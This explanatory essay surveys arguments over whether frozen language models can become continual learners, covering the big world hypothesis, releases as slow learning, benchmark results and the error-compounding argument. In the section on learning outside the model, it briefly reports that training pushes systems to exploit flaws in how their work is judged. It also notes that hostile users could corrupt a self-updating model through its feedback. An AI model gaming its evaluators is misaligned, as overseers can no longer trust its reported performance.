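# Arguments that frozen language models cannot become reliable continual learners, and the replies

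## What a frozen language model is, and what the sceptics claim

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by drawing from those probabilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models in a long and costly phase, then stop training and release them, usually as chat assistants or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. After training stops, the numbers that store what the model learned no longer change. The model can use documents, instructions and corrections that users supply for as long as it can read them, but nothing a user types changes the model.

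Several well-known researchers regard this split between training and use as a defect that larger models will not fix. They think the models lack continual learning, which Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues define in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Others reply that each supposed limit is an engineering choice that can be changed. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the same words differently, and sorting out those differences requires some knowledge of how the models work.

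### How developers build a model and how people use it

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the sceptics, estimates that a typical model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens. He also estimates that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet.

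The network that processes the tokens consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

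The first stage, pretraining, rests on a way of writing down the probability of a whole text. For a text of n tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every distribution over sequences, so breaking a text up this way does not by itself limit which distributions a model can represent. Any limits must come from the network that estimates these probabilities, its training, or how much text it can take in.

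Call the full set of weights θ. Pretraining looks for weights that give high probability to the token that actually comes next, which means making the following loss small:

L(θ) = −(1/n) ∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. Confident mistakes cost most. The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

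θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those slopes and η is the step size. Training repeats the update on successive batches of text. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, class this as learning from observation. People prepare the inputs and targets, and the system has no built-in way to decide which data to seek next.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but is a poor assistant, so developers go on to post-training, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them (human ratings, say, or an automatic check of a mathematical result), and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The general aim, in the notation of Dupoux and colleagues, is to maximise

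J(π) = E[∑ₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the policy π picks an action aₜ in each state sₜ, r is the reward, and the discount γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. At this stage the model does learn by trial and reward, and its weights do change.

Then the developer freezes the weights, θ. To answer a question, the network reads the context c, all the text available to it at that moment, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Such a system is called autoregressive. Every answer therefore depends on both θ and c. A frozen model given five examples of an unfamiliar notation will often handle a sixth correctly. This improvement, called in-context learning, comes entirely from c. The context window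 limits the length of c. By early 2026, according to Transformer, several models had windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

AI companies usually freeze their models, but there are exceptions. Khurram Javed, an AI researcher, describes one in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. As he understands it, the makers of the code editor Cursor gather data from thousands of users of its autocomplete model and then update the model's weights in one batch.

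### What survives a conversation

Suppose a woman who plans deliveries tells an assistant that the Leeds warehouse closes at three on Fridays. Her sentence becomes a dozen or so tokens in the context, and they affect the probability of every token the model writes afterwards. When she asks for a Friday schedule, the assistant can put Leeds first, even though the model's weights have not changed. Transformer notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

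The assistant loses the context when the conversation ends. When she uses it the next morning, it has the same weights θ and an empty context c, so it may well send a van to Leeds at four.

Most products partly make up for this with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored notes and retrieval. The harness might save her sentence in a database and copy it into the context whenever she returns. The model then gets Leeds right again, but only because it rereads the saved sentence each time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* likewise describes a chatbot's recall of a user's name as looking it up in context, without any change to the weights.

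A remark in a conversation can reach the weights only slowly, if the company keeps the transcript and includes it in the training data for its next model. People would choose that data and run the training on the company's timetable, and a single remark among trillions of tokens might leave no usable trace. Dupoux and colleagues are describing this arrangement when they write that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*" and that current AI outsources learning to human experts.

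### What continual learning demands

On any definition, continual learning includes at least remembering a fact like the closing time in Leeds. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. "Improving" covers several demands that people in the debate often fail to distinguish.

The easiest demand to state is that a system keep new information, so that it can use on Friday what it heard on Monday. Stored notes can largely meet this demand if the harness finds the right note.

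Getting better at a job requires more. After a year, a good dispatcher has a longer list of closing times, but she also sees quickly which plan is going to fail, and she could put only part of that skill into writing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes notes and leaves. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and begins. Patel assumes that the notes cannot fully convey the skill. That is plausible for the saxophone but far less obvious for office work, much of which is already text.

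The most demanding sense is forming new concepts that later learning builds on. Our dispatcher might notice that late deliveries follow a pattern nobody had named, name it, and then see things she could not have looked for before. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, treats this as central. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) separates information, which is keeping track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes wholly new ways of thinking about the world, and describes real continual learning as an "ever-growing tower". Byrnes complains that people who work on language models mostly worry about lost information and so propose longer contexts and better notes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also finds current models weakest at roughly this kind of learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next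 one faster and may come to understand the old ones better, but a language model may not learn a new domain as efficiently or reliably as one would hope given its vast training. Unlike most sceptics, the essay also cautions that a system may reach new insights in a field without this ability.

Meeting one demand is therefore weak evidence that a system can meet the next. For example, the fact that a product never forgets a client's preferences is no evidence that it could found a new branch of accounting.

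To be reliable, a continual learner must also keep the abilities it already has. Networks that train on something new often lose earlier abilities, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. After long training they may also suffer loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new things at all. Transformer warns that if a model updated itself on all user feedback, hostile users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably, in time, make it forget its original training. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and perhaps the most prominent sceptic, concedes on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people checked it during post-training and then froze it. A reliable continual learner would have to avoid drifting without that protection. Sutton calls building such a self-consistent mind the biggest ambition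 of Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed, his former student.

### Three readings of "cannot"

The claim that frozen language models cannot become continual learners can be read in at least three ways, depending on what is allowed to change after release.

| Claim | What may change during use | What the claim denies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only | The text in the context window | That fixed weights plus a context can support open-ended learning | A model with only its context that goes on meeting all three demands |
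| Frozen-core | The context, and any notes, tools and retrieval in the harness | That any system built around a frozen model can learn continually | A frozen model with a harness that does so |
| Architecture | All of this, and the weights | That autoregressive language models can become continual learners at all | An autoregressive model that does so by updating its weights |

Each row makes a stronger claim than the one above it. The architecture claim implies the other two, because a model whose weights may change can also leave them alone, and a harness can be empty. If a language model learned continually by changing its weights, the architecture claim would be false, but the frozen-core claim could still be true. If a frozen model became an expert by relying on its own notes, both of those claims would be false, but the context-only claim could still be true, because the model would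 have needed the notes. Only a frozen model that succeeded with nothing but its context would refute all three. Byrnes reads Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as thinking that longer contexts might conceivably be enough for this.

Evidence for one of the sceptics' claims does not necessarily support the others. An experiment in which a model loses track of information in a very long context supports the context-only claim, but it does not show how well the same model would do with well-kept notes.

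Some systems are borderline cases between frozen and weight-changing. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a model while the original weights stay fixed. In test-time training, a system updates some of its weights on the data it is processing while in use, and the rest may stay frozen. Both count as weight-changing systems because they store what they learn in weights, even if most of the model's weights stay fixed. If they succeed, they are evidence against the architecture claim, but they do not show that notes are enough without weight changes.

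The word "cannot" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean that no weights or context could ever make reliable continual learning possible, that suitable weights exist but current training fails to find them, or only that the known methods cost too much today. Byrnes does not claim impossibility. He grants that a language model can trivially do anything through its context, since it could step through any computer program without understanding it, but he sets this aside as unrealistic. Javed makes the second kind of claim about updating weights during use. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he calls the obstacle "absolutely an algorithmic gap", because updating a whole model on a single example damages what it learned before.

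*What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes two possible futures. In one, a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later moves their content into its weights by distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of itself when given extra information. According to the essay, the main obstacle to combining these methods is often the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights frequently, or differently for each user. In the other future, something more fundamental has to change.

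These verdicts need different evidence. Only a proof can establish impossibility, and it applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions. Failed experiments support the second verdict until somebody trains a model that succeeds. The third can stop being true without any new idea, as computing gets cheaper.

### Who holds what

Patel defends the frozen-core claim. Patel (2025) wrote in June 2025 that language models lack fundamental capabilities that humanlike work requires. By August 2026 he was more specific, writing that AIs that can only pass text files from one session to the next will not do whole jobs as competently as people. He does not extend this claim to the architecture. In his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he took the other side and asked why learning from experience could not start from a language model. The post *When Memories Get Good* directly opposes him,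 arguing that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Both could be right, since "most practical purposes" and "whole jobs" are different standards.

Byrnes defends both the context-only claim and the frozen-core claim. He argues that neither a longer context nor any system of scratchpads can replace changes to the weights, and that a model that learned by imitating a learner does not acquire the learner's ability to learn. He excludes systems that update their weights from his argument, but in his replies to readers he predicts that language models in a closed loop could not invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. That prediction is closer to the architecture claim, though he does not argue for that claim. He also explicitly rejects the conclusion that language models cannot scale to superintelligence.

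Sutton blames both the frozen weights and the learning algorithm. When a host of the Sequoia Capital podcast suggested that assistants already learn through memories and context, he answered with the frozen-core claim: "Their weights never change." He bases this on his big world hypothesis, that the world is always too large for any agent to learn in advance. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm that sets a separate step size for every weight and keeps adding new random units to the network.

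It is less clear whether Sutton also holds the architecture claim. In 2025 he told Patel that language models are a bad starting point because a system without a goal has no way to find out, during use, whether it said the right thing. He allowed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always has been. He was extrapolating from the history of the field, not claiming that the approach cannot work. By 2026 he was saying that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, while Javed went further and accepted any amount of pretraining, so long as learning continues afterwards. However, Javed would not retrofit an existing model. The new algorithms have to learn how to learn as they go, so a developer would need to train a new model with them from the start.

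LeCun comes closest to making the architecture claim. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he sees language models as essentially a dead end towards human-level intelligence. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is far less predictable than language. He wants developers to build world models instead, which are internal representations that let a system predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. He has also long argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time.

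LeCun's goal, however, is human-level intelligence, which is different from continual learning. A model could go on learning from text indefinitely and still fall short of his standard for human-level intelligence. Dupoux and colleagues list excessive reliance on language and the lack of learning after deployment as separate concerns about the current approach. LeCun's own alternative also needs a remedy for the lack of learning after deployment. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), from the NYU Center for Data Science, describes work LeCun co-authored on a world model that responds, while planning, to conditions that differ from those of its training.

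## Why a model would need to keep learning after release

The sceptics need a premise about the world as well as their claims about models. The premise is that training leaves out something important, however long it lasts. If developers could build in everything a language model would ever need, as a pocket calculator's makers can with arithmetic, freezing its weights would do no harm, and it would hardly matter whether it could learn continually. Sutton and Javed argue for the premise from the size of the world, and Patel argues for it from what happens when a person starts a job.

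### The big world hypothesis

*The Big World Hypothesis*, a short 2024 paper by Javed and Sutton, argues that in many decision problems an agent (any system that observes and acts) is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. No mind can fully model a world that includes billions of other minds, so it has to use approximations, and Sutton expects them to be severe.

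Limited capacity alone does not show that an agent must keep learning, since it could find the best approximation it has room for and then stop. Sutton argues that an agent meets only one part of the world at a time, so it does better to fit its capacity to that part and refit when it moves on. Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging on a fixed solution.

A toy case shows why tracking can win. Suppose an agent can store one number, which it uses to predict a quantity that is always 0 in one region and always 10 in another. It spends half its time in each region, in stretches of T steps. If it has to choose the number in advance, the best choice under squared error is 5, and the error is 25 at every step. If it stores the last value it saw, it makes one error of 100 on entering a region and none after that. Its average error per step is then

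100 / T

which is below 25 whenever T is greater than 4. The rules of this world never change. Learning pays because the agent is too small to store both facts, and because it stays in each region long enough to benefit from relearning.

The toy case also shows two ways to avoid changing the weights. The first is to give the agent more memory. If it can store two numbers and tell where it is, it makes no errors and needs no further learning. The second is to store the changing number outside the weights. The rule "store the last value" is fixed and only the stored number changes, so a language model could keep that number in its context. The big world argument, if it is sound, therefore shows that something in the system must keep changing, but a further argument is needed to show that the weights must.

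Javed gives the analogy of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed argues that the brain can discard something that has been true for twenty years when it stops being true, and he wants AI systems to be able to do the same. The analogy suggests that some learned behavior is too ingrained for a reminder to correct, but it concerns a bodily skill, and it is unclear how much office work is like that.

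### Whether a larger model could catch up

The obvious reply is to give the agent more memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) works out when that helps by studying a decision-maker with limited memory in a series of increasingly complex worlds. If memory grows faster than complexity, the lowest achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise, memory per state of the world does not grow, and the loss does not vanish. Under a further assumption, performance eventually gets worse even though the decision-maker has more memory in total.

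Whether scaling can remove the need for learning thus depends on whether models grow faster than the world they have to deal with. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* summarises Javed and Sutton as arguing that the world grows more complex as computing grows. That is plausible, since the chips that make one model larger also add other models to the world, and people behave differently because of them. But this is an argument about a trend, and neither man offers a measurement of it on the podcast. The theorem also supports the sceptics less than it may seem to. It covers every method of updating, so even a decision-maker that never stops learning falls short in a big world.

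*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares agents that stop learning with agents that continue. It treats the agent as a finite part of its environment, which is a larger computation. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid that can run any computer program and in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. An agent inside the grid is always smaller than the grid, however much capacity it gains.

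Lewandowski and colleagues then define an objective, interactivity, which rewards an agent for behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from the agent's own past. In their experiments they estimate it roughly as

interactivity ≈ (prediction error if the agent stops learning) − (prediction error if it continues)

In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This follows almost directly from the objective, because an agent that has stopped learning is identical to the baseline and scores zero. But the objective rewards interactivity, which someone who wants a correct tax return has no reason to value. The result shows that an agent never outgrows its world, however much capacity is added, but it leaves open whether a particular useful task requires the agent to keep adapting to it.

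*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different networks converge on the same picture of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds should cope with the real one without further training. Existing benchmarks do little to show which hypothesis is correct. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that the artificial environments built to test continual learning change in unnatural ways and do not really place a small agent in a big world.

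### Synthetic data and simulators

AI companies can also get past the limits of existing text by generating more of it, or by building simulated environments for models to practise in. When a host of the Sequoia Capital podcast raised this, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". He argued that a small program can produce only a small world, which will leave out, for example, the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors and what the people in the room are thinking.

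Javed instead objected that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good, since it is easy to write a program whose output would make a model worse. The host suggested using the loss curve to decide. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. He imagined a customer who wants a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Fifty simulated universes would not teach the drone this, he argued, unless human experts had first worked out what to simulate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

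The host's best counterexample was self-driving cars, which some newer companies train mostly in simulation. Javed did not deny that this works, but asked how many engineers it had taken and how often they had found differences between the simulator and real roads and gone back to fix them. He thinks agents should learn from simulators that they build themselves and correct as they go. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on a real road.

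Sutton objects that simulations are always incomplete, which is true, but a car needs only a simulation good enough for driving. Javed's objection is about labour, since people do the correcting and there are more tasks than experts to simulate them. His objection is strong for the echolocating drone but weaker for tasks with millions of customers, where a team of engineers is a small expense. It would also be weaker if models could design their own practice. In 2025, Patel imagined a model that turns a user's general feedback into a set of checkable exercises and trains on them, though he thought it sounded "really hard".

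### What a video editor learns

In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel reports spending probably more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his show to tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. These are short text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The score bothered him less than the lack of improvement. He still hired people for the work because he could tell a person in general terms what was wrong and expect the next attempt to be better.

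Patel's video editors, by contrast, had become extremely good without anyone designing a training course for each part of their work. They noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and what excited Patel, and changed how they worked. He argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and examine their own failures, and less because of raw intelligence.

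The table fills in the editor's job with details of the kind such work involves.

| What the editor learns | Why no training corpus contains it | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which cuts Patel sends back, and why | He has put only part of his taste into words | His corrections over several months |
| What keeps this channel's audience watching | The viewing figures are private | Access to the figures, and practice in reading them |
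| That a guest wants one story removed | The request is in a private email | A stored note |
| How to use editing software that came out last month | It did not exist when training ended | The manual, or the model's next release |
| Which mistakes this editor keeps making | They appear only once the editor is at work | A record of the editor's past work |

More training before release would supply almost none of this. The developer cannot buy Patel's unspoken preferences from a data supplier, and a model's habitual mistakes on his show do not exist until it has worked there. The premise is therefore far easier to defend for a single workplace than for the whole world, and it does not require assuming that the world is infinitely complex. However, some of these items are much harder to supply than others. The guest's request takes one sentence to convey, while Patel's taste might take months.

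Patel saw models learn some of his taste within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He then rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result, and its next suggestions were good. The model lost that understanding when the session ended. He had similar trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which shortens a long session into a summary. It would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary did not record the reason for the change.

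Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel on the podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

### Learning outside the model

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, draws the opposite conclusion from the essay-writing story. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and begin every session with it. Mowshowitz thinks the Claude Code problem is just as fixable, by writing the reason for the improvement as a comment in the program, where the model will see it before changing anything. For preferences that examples do not convey, he suggests stored memories or LoRA adapters, and occasionally retraining the whole system.

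These suggestions rest on the idea that the learner can be the whole system, including its files, its tools and the people who maintain it. Companies already learn partly in this way. A firm that loses its best editor still has her checklists and templates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the approach to aviation, where engineers succeeded with engines and fixed wings without needing to copy flapping. The post also gives reasons for doubt, including that context windows remain limited and that it is difficult to find the right information to put in them.

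Mowshowitz also thinks Patel's comparison is unfair to the models, because Patel spent a hundred hours on his tools, while a human employee arrives after many years of schooling and may take years more to earn back the cost of training. He cites an estimate from the model Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. If a company put comparable effort into a system for one narrow role, the system might score much higher than five out of ten. This is a fair criticism of Patel's test, but it does not answer his complaint about who does the work. The human editor improved largely by her own efforts, while Mowshowitz's remedies require somebody to notice what the system should remember and make sure it does.

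Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks the gap between people and models is one of degree. His guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples, which reinforcement learning could also do in principle. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work, especially once training pushes them to exploit any flaw in that judgement, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt expected both weaknesses to shrink, and thought some ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) would already fix Patel's podcast tools. If he is right, these jobs do require learning, as Patel says, but they don't require a method that has yet to be invented.

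### New releases as slow learning

Bell and colleagues point out that a fixed model goes out of date as the world changes. Its developer usually responds by training a new model to replace it, so the product changes even though each model is fixed. Over several years, a series of releases gains new facts and skills much as a learner does.

Companies could also shorten the interval between releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, pointed out in his reply to Patel that it describes this happening gradually. In the forecast, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work, until there is almost no difference between releases and continual learning.

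Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models skills before release, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this work would have little point if AI companies were close to a humanlike learner, since the model could pick up such skills at work. This is good evidence that the companies did not have such a learner in late 2025, but weak evidence that they need one, because they can teach skills before release instead, and doing so is cheap when millions of customers want the same skill.

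Another of Patel's arguments makes the substitute look better. In a passage quoted in a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts diminishing returns once models learn from deployment. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. If so, a developer could gather most of the general lessons of consulting once, put them into a release and freeze it. The commenter who quotes him objects that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, which a system has to handle before it can fully replace a person.

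A shared release cannot easily hold knowledge that differs between customers. Javed objects to the pooled updates he attributes to Cursor because he would like to teach his own copy of the model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. Patel's taste in cuts is another example. Training it into everyone's model would be useless to other customers and might harm them.

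Still, broad skill could make the parts of a job that are specific to one workplace quick to learn. An editor who has worked on forty other shows needs less time to learn a new one than a school-leaver does, because she already knows which questions to ask. A model that already knows most of what editors know might need only a page of examples and an afternoon of corrections. If that were true of most jobs, continual learning would be useful but would matter much less than Patel thinks. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, goes further, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for AI's current path.

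In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen replies that he believes continual learning is important, but that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. This is compatible with Javed's view. Developers may be able to train a model to do each task named in advance without further learning, but Javed is concerned with the tasks nobody has named yet, and he thinks there are infinitely many of them.

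### Evidence from paid work and mathematics

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, as judged by evaluators. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top success rate in these reports rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, though none of the models learns on the job in Patel's sense.

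The change in mathematics was, if anything, more striking. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof. In December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras). Progress was also faster than informed observers expected. *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) made a set of forecasts for the year in January and by early March had found one of them clearly too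 conservative.

These results count heavily against Sutton's remark on the podcast that it is bizarre to claim PhD-level expertise for a system that no longer learns at all. Models that do not learn between sessions have now solved problems that defeated specialists for decades, so the claim of expertise is true at least in mathematics. Sutton does have a principled reason to treat mathematics as a special case. He points out that the rules are known in games and formal proof, so a system can plan without first learning how its world behaves. Mathematics is a small world in that sense, and success there is little evidence of how a model would cope with Patel's audience or a worn motor. The results also fall short of what Byrnes wants to see, which is models in a sealed data centre building one new field on top of another with no outside help.

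Freelance work is closer to ordinary employment, but the index uses separate projects that an outsider can complete from a brief. The human professional also starts without months of feedback from the client. So the index measures how good a worker is on arrival, while Patel's complaint is that the model does not improve after that. His complaint would matter less if models started at a high enough level, and the 41.3% result suggests that a growing share of paid work needs little local learning. The result does not show how models would do in jobs that take a person half a year to learn.

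The gains came from new training between releases. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% because Anthropic trained a better model, not because the model practised on customers' projects with its weights frozen. A defender of releases can fairly say that improving models this way has been very fast by the standards of most professions. A sceptic can answer that the weights had to change. Neither point shows that the world is too big to learn in advance. The agents of 2025 may have failed because they were less capable, rather than because they lacked facts that did not yet exist.

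A better test would keep one model fixed, with whatever notes and tools its makers liked, and have it work for a single client for six months alongside a person hired on the same day. It would then compare how much each had improved. Patel's own forecast is similar. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028.

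## Whether errors pile up when text is written one token at a time

An AI editor that worked for one client for six months would write millions of tokens. LeCun's argument implies that it would go wrong long before then, because a model that writes one token at a time risks a mistake with each token. Neither better notes nor regular weight updates would remove the problem, since the editor would still write one token at a time. If the argument is sound, it supports the architecture claim more directly than any argument about frozen weights does.

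Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of this argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, when his slides for a seminar at New York University described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land).

### The formula and its assumptions

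Think of all possible answers to a question as branches of a tree, with a fork at every token. Some branches are correct answers. Suppose that at each token the model leaves the correct branches with probability e and can never return. It survives the first token with probability 1 − e and the first two with probability (1 − e)², so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

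Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model has even odds of still being right:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln 2 / e

The half-life is about 70 tokens (two or three sentences) at an error rate of 1%, and about 700 tokens (roughly a page) at 0.1%.

Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every token, that errors at different tokens are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun mentions independence on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called it a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

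The error rate varies from token to token. Many tokens are almost impossible to get wrong, such as the second half of a long word or a closing bracket. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error, and the other tokens are safe, the answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If every token carried that 1% risk, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The exponent should be the number of decisions, and a longer answer may contain few extra ones.

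Errors also cluster in certain questions. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and makes a fatal error on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, yet it gets about half of all thousand-token answers entirely right. When the error rate varies between questions, the true success rate is higher than the formula gives for the average e.

The third assumption depends on what LeCun means by the set of correct answers. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks, and corrects this to 408. The model left the set when it wrote 398 if a correct answer can't contain any false statements, but it never left if a correct answer only has to reach the right result. On the second reading, errors are unrecoverable by definition, because e is the rate of only those mistakes that no later text could repair. That rate may be far lower than the rate of ordinary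 mistakes, so it can't be measured by counting ordinary mistakes.

Models sometimes correct their own text. Sawtell-Rickson gave Llama 3, a small open model, a sentence claiming that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. The model went on to say that this was untrue and that he runs Facebook. In other attempts it continued from the false premise, so a model of this kind can't be relied on to recover.

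### A model that can get back on track

Miranda's rival to the formula is a chain with two states, on track and off track. A model that is on track slips with probability p at each token, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If qₜ is the chance of being on track after t tokens, then

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − p) qₜ + r (1 − qₜ)

In the long run slips and recoveries balance, so p q = r (1 − q), which gives q = r / (p + r). Starting on track, the model's full path is

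qₜ = r/(p + r) + [p/(p + r)] (1 − p − r)ᵗ

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the chance of being on track settles at about 95% within roughly twenty tokens. If r is zero, the equation reduces to LeCun's.

| Error rate per token | Half-life without recovery | Chance of no error in 1,000 tokens | Chance of being on track at token 1,000, with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 tokens | 0.004% | 95.2% |
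| 0.1% | about 700 tokens | 37% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | about 7,000 tokens | 90% | 99.95% |

The last two columns differ so much because they measure different things. The model in the first row slips about ten times in 1,000 tokens and stays off track for about five tokens each time, so it is on track for about 950 of the 1,000 tokens but almost never gets through all of them without a slip.

The last column is the relevant one for a long calculation where the reader needs only the final figure. The second-to-last column matters more for an agent that sends payments or deletes files as it goes, because a later correction does not restore deleted files.

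Many jobs fall between these cases. A computer program or a formal proof has to be entirely right, but somebody can check it before anyone uses it. Suppose a perfect checker examines a draft, and the model makes an unrecoverable error on 1% of tokens. If the checker examines only complete drafts of 1,000 tokens, the model will need about 23,000 attempts on average. If the checker instead examines each block of 50 tokens, a block passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. The model rewrites only the blocks that fail, so it writes about 1,650 tokens on average to get 1,000 correct ones.

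Checking in small blocks therefore makes the computation needed grow roughly linearly with the length of the text instead of exponentially, without changing how the model writes. So Miranda thinks we should compare autoregressive models with and without a checker, such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are long texts with no invalid step. However, few workplaces have anything like Lean, and no program can determine whether Patel will like an editor's cut.

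### What happens when a simple task gets long

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models stay correct on a task that is difficult only because it is long. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

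They start from LeCun's formula turned around. If a model gets each step right with probability a and never repairs an error, the longest task it can finish with probability s is

H = ln s / ln a

For a success rate of s = 0.5, raising per-step accuracy a from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model can complete from 69 steps to 693. On a single-step test, the same improvement would look negligible. The exponential that LeCun uses to argue against language models therefore also makes small gains in accuracy very valuable.

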